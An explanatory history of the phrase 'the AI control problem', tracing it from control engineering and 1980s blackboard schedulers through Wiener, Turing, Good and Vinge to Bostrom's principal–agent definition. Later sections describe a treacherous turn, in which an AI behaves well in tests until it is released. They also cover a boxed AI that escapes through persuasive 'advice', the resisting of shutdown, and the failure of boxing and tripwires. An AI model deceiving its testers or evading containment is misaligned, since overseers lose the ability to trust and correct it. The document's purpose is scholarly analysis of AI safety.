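# How the meaning of "the AI control problem" has changed since the 1950s

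## What the phrase has meant and how a change of meaning can be shown

"The control problem" is a name for several different problems in artificial intelligence (AI). The best known is the one the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*: how the makers of a machine far more intelligent than any person could make sure in advance that it would not act against their interests. Programmers, engineers and psychologists used the phrase for other problems, in some cases decades earlier. Politicians have since talked about "control" of AI in senses that do not closely match any of these.

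So the meaning of the sentence "we must solve the control problem" depends a good deal on who hears it.

To an AI programmer in 1985, "the control problem" would have meant how a program should choose its next step when many were possible and the choice wasn't obvious. *Integrating Diverse Reasoning Methods in the BB1 Blackboard Control Architecture* (Johnson and Hayes-Roth, 1987) describes one such program, which modelled the shapes of proteins. On every cycle, it rated its pending actions against a plan and ran the one with the highest rating. Some actions changed the plan, which changed the ratings on the next cycle. Solving the control problem meant getting the program to use its effort well, and failing to solve it put nobody in danger.

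A philosopher in 2014 would have thought of Bostrom's machine, and of human extinction if its makers got it wrong. A specialist in human operators in 2019 would have thought of the person at the console: people who supervise a reliable automatic system come to trust it too much, and miss the rare occasion when it fails. (The machine needs no goals for this to happen. It only has to be right most of the time.)

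In 2023, what "control" meant in discussions of AI could vary from one legislator to another. The transcript of a US Senate subcommittee hearing on 25 July, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows two senators using the word for different fears within minutes of each other. Richard Blumenthal, the chair, feared that nobody would control the machines, and spoke of "an intelligence device out of control" that might resist being turned off. Josh Hawley's "true nightmare" was AI "controlled by one or two or three corporations".

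Even the "we" in the sentence is ambiguous. In December 2014, members of the online forum LessWrong were reading Bostrom's book together. In a comment on one of the weekly posts, *Superintelligence 13*, a political scientist objected that the others wrote "we", "us" and "our", whereas politics always includes "them".

### Who uses the phrase

Control engineers design the devices that hold an aircraft level or a furnace at the right temperature. They use "control problem" as an everyday term for any case where someone has a system to steer, a target for it, and inputs to choose. Human factors specialists study the people who operate such systems. AI researchers build programs that reason, plan or learn, and some have borrowed the engineers' mathematics and vocabulary.

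The philosophers of superintelligence are a much smaller group. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) points out that Bostrom deliberately left open how anyone would build one. An online community close to these philosophers formed around LessWrong and around the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000. Its members now mostly talk about "alignment". Narrowly, the word means an AI trying to do what its operator wants. Broadly, it means everything needed for advanced AI to have good results.

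"AI safety" means work on preventing harm from AI systems, though some people use it to cover all harms and others only catastrophes. "AI ethics" means work on fairness, accountability, transparency and the social effects of systems already in use. Companies and governments use "responsible AI" for principles and procedures that together cover fairness, privacy, safety, accountability and oversight.

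Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped who wrote papers with whom at twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 and found that about 83% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. They write that safety researchers treat alignment as "a problem of control", while ethics researchers treat it as "a problem of justice".

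Policymakers hear from all of these groups, often on the same afternoon.

### Four kinds of change

A term broadens when it comes to cover more than it did. *Survey in Characterizing Semantic Change* (de Sá, Da Silveira and Pruski, 2024) gives the example of "cell", which once meant only a room in a prison. A possible case in AI comes from the same Senate hearing, where the computer scientist Stuart Russell defined "the problem of control" as keeping power forever over entities more powerful than ourselves. He then gave the example of social media algorithms, which engineers had trained to maximise clicks and which had learned to manipulate users. These algorithms don't fit his definition, because a program that ranks posts is not more powerful than humanity. If other speakers picked up Russell's example and dropped the definition, the term would have broadened.

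A word's meaning can also narrow. "Deer", for example, once meant any animal. "Loss of control" may also be narrowing in writing about AI policy. In ordinary English, a driver on ice can lose control, and so can a founder who sells too many shares, but a House of Lords Library briefing uses the phrase in a heading for autonomous AI systems that may "evade human oversight and control".

In replacement, a new word comes to express an existing meaning. *Survey of Computational Approaches to Lexical Semantic Change Detection* (Tahmasebi, Borin and Jatowt, 2018) gives the example of "nice", which meant foolish until the word "foolish" replaced it in that sense. The obvious candidate in AI is "alignment", as a newer name for much of what Bostrom called the control problem.

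Separate coinage happens when two groups arrive at the same phrase independently. English has "bat" the animal and "bat" the club, for example, and neither word came from the other. The programmer's control problem and Bostrom's also look like separate coinages, because "control" and "problem" are common words that two people could combine without one influencing the other.

The distinction between broadening and separate coinage matters a great deal in this history, but the linguists' definitions don't quite separate the two. De Sá and colleagues say a word broadens when it "gains new meanings" and so applies to more concepts. By that standard every separate coinage is also a broadening, and "control problem" has broadened more or less trivially. A more useful, stricter standard is that a term has broadened only if people who knew the narrower use developed the wider one from it.

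### The word and the worry

Long before anyone called it the control problem, people feared that machines might take over. Samuel Butler wrote about the possibility in 1863. Alan Turing warned in 1951 that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In 1993 the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge considered what might follow if people could neither prevent nor confine such a machine.

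Burden et al. tell this story under the heading of "the alignment problem" and call the early speculations its "nascent stirrings". That is reasonable in a history of the worry, since a worry can be older than its name, but it would be a mistake in a history of the word. Good used "control" as ordinary English, and nothing in the sentence suggests a name for a field of study. The word can also appear without the worry, as in Johnson and Hayes-Roth's paper about control in AI, which expresses none of Turing's fear.

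To trace the term, one collects its uses and works out what each writer meant. Tracing the fear of losing power to machines requires a different search, for whatever names people gave that fear. Searching only for the term will miss Turing, but that search is needed to find most of what "control problem" has meant.

### What each kind of evidence can bear

Publications are the best evidence of what a phrase meant to specialists at a given date, because authors define their terms and cite the people they took them from. Citations are also the main way to tell whether a phrase's meaning broadened or someone coined the phrase again independently, although a missing citation is only weak evidence that there was no influence.

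Publications are poorer evidence for what a whole field cared about. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 conference papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, all hand-picked, then had a language model screen the matches and kept 6,442. They classed each paper as safety, ethics or mixed according to which keywords it contained. They left out preprints because these aren't peer reviewed and could cause papers to be counted twice. Those reasons are defensible, but a good deal of writing on advanced AI appears first as a preprint or a forum post. A larger problem is that the keywords define the camps. If safety researchers changed their terms, a fixed list could show a change in the size of the field when only its vocabulary had changed. The division also looks less sharp given that 51% of authors with at least two papers in the set had matched keywords from both lists.

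Hearing transcripts record who said what, on which day, sometimes under oath. They can show people using the same word side by side, as Blumenthal and Hawley did. They can also show whether a phrase was deliberate. Russell's written testimony, published in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), gives nearly the same definition of the problem of control as his spoken testimony, so the wording was deliberate. But a transcript can't show that anyone on the committee adopted a witness's meaning, and politicians often speak in ways that fit several meanings. In a House of Lords debate on 29 January 2026, Baroness Neville-Jones said that "Control is the key issue" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The context was a possible pause in AI development, so she may have meant control of the machines, of the companies, or of the pace, and plausibly all three.

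Laws are firmer evidence, since legislators have to agree on words that courts can apply. But laws arrive late, their wording comes out of bargaining, and a statute's definitions apply only to that statute. Legislators might require human oversight because they fear a bored operator, an unfair decision or a runaway machine, and the requirement alone doesn't show which fear led them to vote for it.

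Mission statements show how an organisation wanted donors, recruits and the public to see it. They are useful when the wording changes on a known date, but an organisation's aims and wording can change at different times. The Singularity Institute began with the mission of building safe advanced AI and later turned to the dangers such AI would pose. Burden et al. can date its renaming as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to 2012, but they cannot say exactly when its purpose changed.

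### Why counting the phrase misleads

The number of papers per year that contain "control problem" can't show how Bostrom's sense of the phrase has spread, because far more papers use it in the engineering sense. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 papers a year use the engineering sense and 50 use Bostrom's. If the engineering papers increased by 3% and Bostrom's sense disappeared, the total would still rise by 250. Adding "artificial intelligence" to the search only partly helps, because AI researchers who teach a robot arm to move are also working on a control problem in the engineering sense.

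More sophisticated statistical methods have a related problem. Tahmasebi and colleagues describe a method that takes the fifteen words on either side of each use of a term, converts them into a vector (a list of numbers that summarises the context), and measures how similar the contexts are by averaging the cosine of the angle between pairs of vectors. If a term's contexts grow less alike from one period to the next, the term appears to have broadened. But they warn that an apparent broadening may really be "a stable sense and an added sense". The mix of genres in the collection also affects the score.

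Both warnings apply to "control problem". A collection of texts from 1985 would be full of feedback loops and program schedulers, and one from 2020 would also include philosophers writing about extinction. The average similarity would probably fall and the method would show a broadening, even though no engineer had changed what they meant by the phrase. A slower alternative is to read the uses, note the definition each writer gives, and check whose work the writer had read.

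### The common account

The usual account is roughly that "the control problem" began as a narrow technical term for the problem of keeping a superintelligence from harming its makers. As AI became a public issue and more people used the term, it is said to have broadened to cover responsible AI in general, including bias, privacy, accountability and corporate power.

To confirm this, one would need enough later writers using "control problem" for those wider concerns to show that the use isn't one person's habit. One would also need evidence that they took the term from Bostrom or his readers. Such a change would naturally start with small slips in paraphrase. In 2014 the philosopher John Danaher, in a series of posts carried by the think tank IEET, glossed the control problem as the problem of "containing existential risk". His gloss describes an outcome to avoid, whereas Bostrom had described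 a relation between makers and their machine, and it could include dangers that Bostrom's version leaves out.

The story would be weaker if the wide uses had separate origins, as the operator's problem does in research on pilots and plant workers, or if "control problem" had stayed narrow while another term widened. There are early hints of the second possibility. HandWiki's *AI-Control Problem* (2022) still defines the problem by superintelligence alone. It adds that solutions might also be useful for existing AI, but this doesn't widen the meaning of the term. The wiki article is a copy, so its text may be older than its date. Roytburg and Miller (2025) use "alignment" to cover both safety and ethics, and keep "AI control" for one technique within safety, constraining harmful behaviour.

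Russell's testimony supports both a broad and a narrow reading of the term. His social media example stretches it, but just before giving that example he had listed bias, disinformation, manipulation and effects on employment as well-recognised risks, then set "the problem of control" apart from them as the subject of a decade's work. He would have had no reason to separate them if he already used the phrase as a catch-all.

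## 1950 to 1999: three different questions about control

By the 1960s, "the control problem" meant an engineering problem with a standard mathematical form. AI programmers later used the same name for a different problem in their own work. Meanwhile, a few mathematicians were asking whether people could stay in charge of very capable machines, but that question had no agreed name.

### The engineer's problem

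An engineer starts with a system whose condition changes over time. Its condition at any moment is its state, x, which may be one number or a long list of them. The engineer can also set an input, u. An equation gives the rate at which the state changes:

dx/dt = f(x, u)

In the optimal control problem, the engineer also assigns a cost to each combination of state and input, and looks for the input that minimizes the total cost over time. Richard Bellman in California and Lev Pontryagin's group in Moscow developed general methods for this in the 1950s.

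Take a draughty greenhouse. Let x be how many degrees warmer it is than the air outside, and let u be the heating, in degrees per hour. Suppose that each hour the greenhouse leaks heat at three quarters of the temperature difference, so that

dx/dt = −0.75x + u

The grower wants x to be 8. Holding it there takes a steady u of 6, since 0.75 × 8 = 6. Suppose also that the running cost is (x − 8)² + (u − 6)², which penalises both a wrong temperature and any departure from the steady heater setting. If the grower adds up this cost over all future time, the best rule is

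u = 6 + 0.5(8 − x)

From a cold start, the heater begins at 10 and gradually drops towards 6. After an hour the greenhouse is 2.3 degrees below the target, compared with 3.8 degrees if the heater had stayed at 6. If the grower gives the heater term a tenth of its previous weight, the 0.5 in the rule becomes 2.5 and the heater starts at 26.

The rule is an example of feedback because the input depends on the measured state. A household thermostat uses a cruder form of feedback, turning the heating fully on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough.

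A prior question is whether any input would work. Rudolf Kalman introduced the idea of controllability around 1960. A system is controllable if some choice of inputs can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. The greenhouse is controllable if the grower can cool it as well as heat it. But suppose one boiler warms two identical greenhouses equally. If they start at the same temperature, no boiler setting will make one warmer than the other, so the pair is not controllable.

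"Uncontrollable" in this sense has nothing to do with danger or resistance. The mathematics also takes the cost function as given, so a grower who specifies the wrong target temperature will get the lowest-cost way of reaching it.

### The programmer's problem

Barbara Hayes-Roth, a computer scientist at Stanford, explicitly defined the AI programmer's version of "the control problem" in *A Blackboard Architecture for Control* (1985). Her abstract defines it as "which of its potential actions should an AI system perform at each point" in solving a problem (reprinted in Bond and Gasser, *Readings in Distributed Artificial Intelligence*, 2014). She thought the problem was fundamental to all cognitive processes, so she meant it to apply to human thinking too.

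Her solution built on the blackboard system, a design that dates to a speech-understanding program of the 1970s. Corkill's 1991 introduction, *Blackboard Systems*, compares the design to a group of specialists sitting by a large blackboard with a problem written on it. Each specialist watches until there is enough on the board to work with, then adds a contribution, which may allow another specialist to contribute. In the program, the specialists are separate modules, or "knowledge sources", and the board is a shared database.

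Several specialists may want to write on the blackboard at once. Corkill notes that providing only one piece of chalk would settle this, but would favour the fastest specialist over the most useful. A blackboard system therefore has a separate control component. Each module with something to add gives a quick estimate of its contribution's value and the resources it would need, and the control component picks one. It has to choose without the modules' own expertise, or they would no longer be independent of each other.

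Hayes-Roth treated this choice as a separate problem and gave it a second blackboard. Some knowledge sources work on the task on the first board, while others use the second to build and revise a plan of which kinds of action to favour. A scheduler then rates the pending actions against the plan.

The protein-modelling program that Johnson and Hayes-Roth described in 1987 used this architecture, and they followed part of its work one cycle at a time. The program was fitting together the pieces of a protein, including several helices (coiled stretches of the chain). It could "anchor" a helix by working out where it could lie relative to a fixed reference helix, or "yoke" two helices by using the constraints between them to narrow down where both could lie.

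On cycle 27, the highest-rated action was to yoke helices 2 and 3, with a rating of 196. The program couldn't run it yet because helix 3 had no anchor, so the scheduler chose the highest-rated action that could run, which was to anchor helix 2, rated 92.

A simple scheduler might have kept going with the best action still blocked in the queue. Here, the blocked action triggered a control knowledge source, which added an item to the plan favouring actions that would help anchor helix 3. Anchoring helix 2 had also left an unmanageable number of possible positions for it, so another control knowledge source added an item favouring actions that would reduce them. These two additions took cycles 28 and 29. On cycle 30 the scheduler rated the pending actions against the longer plan and chose to anchor helix 3. On cycle 31 the program removed the item about helix 3, which was now satisfied. Over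 cycles 32 and 33 it reduced helix 2's possible positions and removed that item too, and on cycle 34 it yoked the two helices.

Four of those eight cycles dealt with the plan and did not directly advance the work on the protein. This kind of control adds computation, and whether the benefits justify that overhead is an empirical question. Johnson and Hayes-Roth left discussion of the overhead to another paper, but reported that the evidence so far suggested a net saving in computation.

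In Hayes-Roth's sense, then, the program controls itself. Whether a person could stop it doesn't come into the problem.

### Whether people can stay in charge

In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk first broadcast on BBC radio on 15 May, Turing (1951) granted that people might keep thinking machines in check by "turning off the power at strategic moments". But he was troubled by the blow to human pride, because even if people could do this, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes the passage as an early statement of the idea of superintelligence.

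Turing's line about expecting the machines to take control comes from another talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), which he gave on a discussion programme made in Manchester. He argued that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage, therefore, they would take control, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. *Irony with a Point*, a 2023 study of the talk, notes that Turing had been speaking of intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs. The warning may therefore be partly a joke at their expense, so reading it as a plain forecast is risky.

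Norbert Wiener was more plainly worried. A mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In a 1949 essay, later quoted in the magazine Vice, he wrote that every degree of independence given to a machine is "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes".

Wiener made the full argument eleven years later in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He rejected the reassurance that nothing comes out of a machine that people haven't put into it, and that they can therefore always step in and change what it does. His counterexample was a draughts program that looked back over past games and adjusted how much weight it gave to things like captured pieces and mobility. After ten to twenty hours of play and training, such a program could beat the person who wrote it. Wiener concluded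 that these machines were no longer under their maker's "completely effective control".

The machine escaped the programmer's control only in a fairly limited sense. The programmer could no longer foresee its moves, but could still turn it off and had chosen the factors it could weigh.

Wiener's next point was about time. To prevent a disaster, it isn't enough to have some action available that would change the machine's course. People must also find out soon enough that they need to take it. He compared the situation to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work perfectly well but don't tell him what position he is in, so he cannot stand up. In the engineer's terms, a system could be fully controllable and its operator could still be too late. (Psychologists who study the operators of automated plants have since worked on a related difficulty.)

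The best-known part of the article is about the goals people give machines. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which could bankrupt its owner by making bottles he couldn't sell before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also imagined a machine that learned to fight a nuclear war by playing war games, because getting enough experience from real nuclear wars would probably kill everyone. If the rules for winning the game didn't match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points even if the country didn't survive. He advised people to make certain, before starting any machine they couldn't interfere with once it was running, that "the purpose put into the machine" was what they actually wanted and not just "a colorful imitation of it".

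Wiener's question is about the cost function, which the engineer's mathematics takes as given. The purpose has to be right in advance only to the extent that nobody will be able to fix it later. A factory owner who checks the sales figures every week can survive a badly chosen purpose, because he can correct it after a few days of surplus bottles. So Wiener's argument supports slower machines and better monitoring as much as more careful instructions.

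He also made a stronger claim, which seems less well supported. He wrote that people want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", and that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman masters. But a Greek slave had wishes of his own before anyone bought him. It isn't obvious that a machine would have wishes of its own, and the bottle factory does its damage without them.

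I. J. Good, by contrast, badly wanted an ultraintelligent machine to be built. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he already expected a machine that could design a better one to set off an "explosion". He thought this might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". His 1965 article, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

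Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better ones, which could design better ones still, leaving human intelligence far behind. He therefore called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough". Bostrom later quoted the passage.

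Good's condition relies on the machine to explain how to control it, so people would need its cooperation before they had the means to secure it. A machine that wasn't docile could give bad advice. Good expected to teach the machine by positive and negative reinforcement, much as one teaches a child, but he didn't connect this with making it docile. He went straight on to what the machine would be worth. One estimate had put the value of the economist John Maynard Keynes to the world at 100,000 million pounds or more, and Good suggested a million times that, a "megakeynes", although he conceded that "the sign is uncertain".

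In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quoted this argument and complained that Good had not pursued "its most disturbing consequences". Vinge thought such a machine would not be a human tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. He expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030, and he discussed ways people might try to prevent or contain it.

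He argued that laws against building it would fail because every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a ban only ensures someone else builds it first.

Vinge argues that physical confinement would fail too. He asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house, with only a limited link to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over several years, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set them free. At that ratio, ten years for the prisoner is about five minutes for the masters, who could take in very little advice in that time, though the prisoner would have months to work on every sentence. The thought experiment makes a good case that listening to a confined machine is dangerous. It doesn't show that confinement fails if nobody listens, but then there would be little reason to build the machine.

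The remaining option was to build rules into the machine's mind, like the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Vinge objected that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous ones. That reasoning depends on competition, so it is much weaker when a single developer has a long lead, or when developers have agreed on the same rules and can check on each other.

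### Who used the phrase

Wiener stated the worry early and carefully, but his 1960 article never uses the phrase "the control problem", which later histories sometimes credit to him. The closest he came was in his opening lines, where he recalled having written about "the problems of control and communication in the living organism and the machine". That was the subject of his book *Cybernetics*, where he meant control in the engineer's sense. He called the danger itself "a moral problem" and compared it to slavery. *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, a post on LessWrong, describes the connection more carefully, as a "strong overlap" between some of his passages and the forum's discussions of AI risk.

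Turing, Good and Vinge didn't use "the control problem" as a name either. The phrase appears in neither of Turing's warnings. He had written of "the control" in 1950, but he meant the part of a computer that takes the instructions in order. Good didn't use the phrase in his introduction or in his pages on the value of ultraintelligent machines, and the rest of his article is mostly about memory and meaning. He did call the brain "a complex communication and control system", but that is also engineering vocabulary. Vinge wrote of a runaway "beyond any hope of control" and gave the problem no name other than "the Singularity". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a timeline of early ideas, lists Turing under "machine takeover" and Good under the need for human-friendly goals, but those labels date from 2012.

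Wiener's work is the one place where the engineer's problem and the worry about machines are connected. His point about not knowing when to switch a machine off came directly from his work on feedback. So some of what "control" meant in the worry about machines came from engineering, though the name "control problem" did not.

There is no sign of even that much contact between the programmers and the worriers. Johnson and Hayes-Roth opened with a list of earlier research on how programs control their own reasoning, which went back to 1959 but did not include Turing, Wiener or Good. Vinge's thirty numbered sources include Good, the roboticist Hans Moravec and a lot of science fiction, but nothing by Hayes-Roth and nothing on control theory.

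They don't include Turing or Wiener either, so the worry didn't pass through a single chain of writers. Turing and Wiener both referred back to Butler, and Vinge built on Good. Good, who had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park during the war, may have picked up some of the worry in conversation there.

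## 2000 to 2014: Bostrom defines the control problem

In the early 2000s, people who worried about superintelligence called their subject "Friendly AI" rather than "the control problem". Yudkowsky introduced the term in a 2001 paper, *Creating Friendly AI*, for an advanced AI whose plans would benefit people and not harm them, whether or not it had a friendly manner.

People who built a Friendly AI would not need to hold it in check, and Yudkowsky distrusted schemes that relied on people to do so. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, a 2008 post, he considered an AI that only answers questions and leaves people to act on the answers. The thought of "humans exerting detailed control over literally superhuman capabilities" did not easily reassure him. A full Friendly AI, by contrast, would manage the consequences of its actions itself.

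Bostrom's early work also focused on the machine's goals. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he argued that a superintelligence might become unstoppably powerful, so its designers must give it "human-friendly motivations" from the start. Unlike Wiener, he saw no necessary conflict between intelligence and obedience. He wrote that people are rarely willing slaves, but that a superintelligence's highest goal could quite possibly be to serve humanity, with no wish to revolt. Its sole goal could equally be to make as many paperclips as possible, and it could resist any attempt to change that goal. He also thought the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years.

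Bostrom's 2003 paper already contained most of what he later called the control problem, though it didn't use that name. On his website, he now describes the paper as being about "what is now called the AI alignment problem", a third name for much the same ideas.

### From Friendly AI to the control problem

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom published *Thinking inside the box*, about an "Oracle AI" that acts in the world only by answering questions. The subtitle is "using and controlling an Oracle AI", and the abstract mentions "various methods of control". In both, control is something one does to an oracle. The abstract also describes the general difficulty that a superintelligent system could direct the future according to flawed goals, but it calls this only "this issue" and doesn't use "control" to name the problem.

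Bostrom's vocabulary was already circulating by 2012, when Muehlhauser borrowed the term "perverse instantiation" from one of his forthcoming works for a timeline. The term means that a machine achieves the goal its makers gave it in a way they never intended.

The first clear sign of "control problem" as a rival term to "Friendly AI" is in an August 2013 LessWrong discussion, *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* The computer engineer Wei Dai noticed that the researchers Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman had started writing about "AI control problems", and asked whether the term was a wise choice before more people adopted it. (A link on another post, *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, dates one of the comments to 11 August.)

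Dai had three objections to the word "control". A person could have perfect control of an AI and still be extremely dangerous, since most people aren't very altruistic or rational. The word also suggested that researchers could solve the problem bit by bit, as they improved their control mechanisms. And it put the problem in the same class as "aircraft flight control", but Dai thought most of the difficulty was philosophical.

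Shulman replied that Bostrom used the term in his then-unpublished book. He accepted that it was ambiguous and promised to mention this to Bostrom, but he thought "Friendliness just sounds silly". He used "safe" as well, but people can make an AI safe simply by limiting what it can do, which loses the benefits. He also liked that "control" separated the issues AI raises from the older problem that people don't know what to do with their society in the long term.

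This exchange is good evidence that Bostrom's term was coined independently of the engineers' term. Dai treated the resemblance to flight control as an unfortunate accident, and Shulman didn't defend it by saying the term was borrowed deliberately. The exchange doesn't show who used the new term first. Bostrom thanks both Christiano and Shulman in *Superintelligence*, and any of the three could have heard it from another in conversation.

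The exchange also shows "control problem" partly replacing "Friendly AI". The newer term covered much of the same subject matter but emphasized the difficulty rather than the solution. The older term remained in use, including by Bostrom. *Why We Need Friendly AI*, which he and Muehlhauser published in 2014, uses it for an AI with humane values encoded in its goals.

### The two principal–agent problems

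The preface to *Superintelligence* defines the control problem as "the problem of how to control what the superintelligence would do". Chapter 9 makes this definition more precise using an idea from economics.

A principal is someone who appoints an agent to act in the principal's interests. In his posts for IEET, Danaher gives the example of hiring an agent to find you a house. You can't tell how many houses the agent really looked at, or whether they got you the best price. The agent wants a fee and won't have to live in the house. The problem arises because the agent's interests differ from yours and the agent knows things you don't.

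Bostrom finds two such relationships in a project to build a superintelligence.

In the first principal–agent problem, the principal is the project's sponsor, which could be anything from one person to all of humanity. The agents are the scientists and programmers, who might sabotage the project or turn it to their own ends. Employers know this kind of problem well, and Bostrom lists some standard remedies: background checks, software that records who changed what, and several independent auditors. These cost money and slow the work down, so a project in a close race may skimp on them. Bostrom thinks the results could be catastrophic, so he takes the problem seriously even though it is familiar.

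In the second principal-agent problem, the project is the principal and the superintelligence is the agent. The project wants to ensure that the system it builds will not harm the project's interests. The programmers, who were agents in the first problem, are now principals. Loyal programmers could therefore build a disastrous machine, while a machine built by treacherous programmers could obey them perfectly.

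Bostrom calls the second problem unprecedented. An employer can usually rely on courts, fines and dismissal to keep an agent in line, because the agent is not powerful enough to ignore them. Bostrom argues that such sanctions can't restrain an agent with a "decisive strategic advantage", by which he means a large enough lead over everyone else to dominate the world. He also thinks the other usual safeguard fails, which is to watch how the agent behaves before trusting it with more.

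Bostrom isn't entirely consistent about which of these he calls "the control problem". He first uses the name for the sponsor's whole difficulty and divides "this control problem" into two parts, but a page later he uses it for the second part alone. His early readers differed in the same way. Danaher uses the name only for the second part, while *Superintelligence 13*, the reading group's post on the chapter, uses it for both.

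The two versions also differ in what the superintelligence must do. In the first, the sponsor wants it to "realize the sponsor's goals". In the second, it only has to avoid harming the project's interests, so a superintelligence that stayed idle forever would solve the second problem but not the first. Later writers identified the second problem with alignment.

### Why good behaviour in tests isn't enough

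Bostrom argues that a long record of good behaviour in a controlled setting would not show that an AI is safe to release. An AI with unfriendly goals would also have a reason to behave well if it were clever enough to see that good behaviour would get it released, so it would act like a friendly one until then.

In a hypothetical example, testers think a machine is equally likely to be friendly or unfriendly. A friendly machine passes their test 99% of the time, and an unfriendly one that doesn't understand the test passes 20% of the time. A pass therefore raises the probability that a machine is friendly from 50% to about 83%. But if unfriendly machines understand the test and also pass 99% of the time, the probability stays at 50% no matter how many times the machine passes.

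Bostrom calls the moment when such a machine stops cooperating "the treacherous turn". He argues that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous", and illustrates this with a scenario in which driverless cars and military drones have fewer accidents over some decades as they get smarter. People conclude from the statistics that smarter AI is safer AI. This is true of the cars and drones, but a laboratory then applies the same lesson to a machine that can plan around its makers, and the lesson no longer holds.

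An AI can make the treacherous turn without having planned it. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. For years, the best it can do is give helpful answers and earn money, which pleases everyone. Then it becomes capable enough to put electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. Its goal has not changed, and its earlier helpfulness was not a pretence.

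The argument applies only to machines that can plan well enough to see what a test is for, or that will later find options they don't have now. It gives no reason to ignore a test that a machine fails.

### Capability control and motivation selection

Since watching the machine isn't enough, Bostrom looks for other methods. He sorts them into capability control, which limits what a superintelligence can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals.

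Bostrom names four kinds of capability control. Boxing restricts the system's contact with the outside world. Incentive methods place it in an environment where cooperation serves its goals. Stunting limits its intellectual abilities or its access to information. Tripwires are checks that shut the system down if they detect signs of danger.

Bostrom thinks several of these could help during development, but he doubts that they would contain a full superintelligence. They also constrain only one machine, so if one project stunts its AI until it is harmless, another can still build a dangerous one. *Superintelligence 13* similarly compares capability control to slowing down AI research, since both buy time to look for a solution. The post adds that this view may be too pessimistic, because a controlled AI might help people reach a more stable situation.

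Motivation selection also has four methods. The most obvious is direct specification, in which the makers write down the rules or values they want the machine to follow. Under Asimov's first law, for example, a robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm. This leaves unclear how the robot should weigh a large risk to a few people against a small risk to many, or whether stopping a sadist from tormenting his victim counts as harming the sadist. Human laws work despite such vagueness because judges and juries apply common sense and legislators can amend them. Bostrom thinks people probably can't write such rules for a superintelligence and get them right the first time.

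Giving the machine a single aim, such as maximising the balance of pleasure over pain, is no easier. Its makers would have to define pleasure in computer code. If they made a small mistake, the machine could fill the universe with computations that meet the definition but feel nothing.

Domesticity means giving the machine modest goals, such as answering questions while affecting the world as little as possible. Such goals are probably easier to specify, but the makers still have to define a "small" effect in a way that matches what people care about.

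With indirect normativity, the makers specify a process for finding the machine's values instead of choosing the values themselves. For example, the machine's goal might be to do whatever people would have wanted it to do if they had thought about it long and hard. Bostrom considers this approach very important.

The last method is augmentation, in which the project starts with a mind whose motives are already acceptable and makes it more intelligent. The risk is that its motives change in the process.

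The boundary between the two classes can be hard to see. Danaher found incentive methods slightly confusing because they seemed to overlap with motivation selection. In Bostrom's example, a billionaire sets up a charitable foundation, writes its purpose into the bylaws and appoints directors who share her aims. These steps are motivation selection, because they shape the foundation's goals. The threat of legal fines or closure is an incentive method, because it gives the foundation a reason to behave well whatever its goals are.

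*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university seminar's reconstruction of the book's argument, overstates Bostrom's position when it concludes that motivation selection is the only control method with a chance of avoiding disaster. He thought domesticity and boxing worked naturally together, and that several independent safeguards would improve the odds. But he had little trust in capability control against a full superintelligence, so it is fair to say that he put most of his hope in motivation selection.

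### The assumptions that made the problem narrow

A principal–agent problem isn't necessarily a disaster; the result may only be that someone overpays for a house. Bostrom therefore needs further assumptions to argue that such a problem could lead to human extinction.

Most importantly, Bostrom argues that the first superintelligence might well gain a decisive strategic advantage, making it so much more powerful than anything else that its goals would determine the future. According to his orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. According to his instrumental convergence thesis, very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and removing threats. A superintelligence whose only final goal was to calculate the digits of pi would have reason to acquire matter to build computers. People are made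 of matter it could use, and they would be a threat to its goal because they might try to switch it off.

If several systems of similar power held each other in check, each project might still fail to get the machine it wanted, but a single failure would no longer decide everything. Bostrom compares this to a billionaire whose new foundation gets its mission from a random word generator: "not a species-level threat, but surely a wasted opportunity". Catastrophe therefore follows from his definition of the control problem only when combined with the assumption that one system is too powerful for the others to hold in check.

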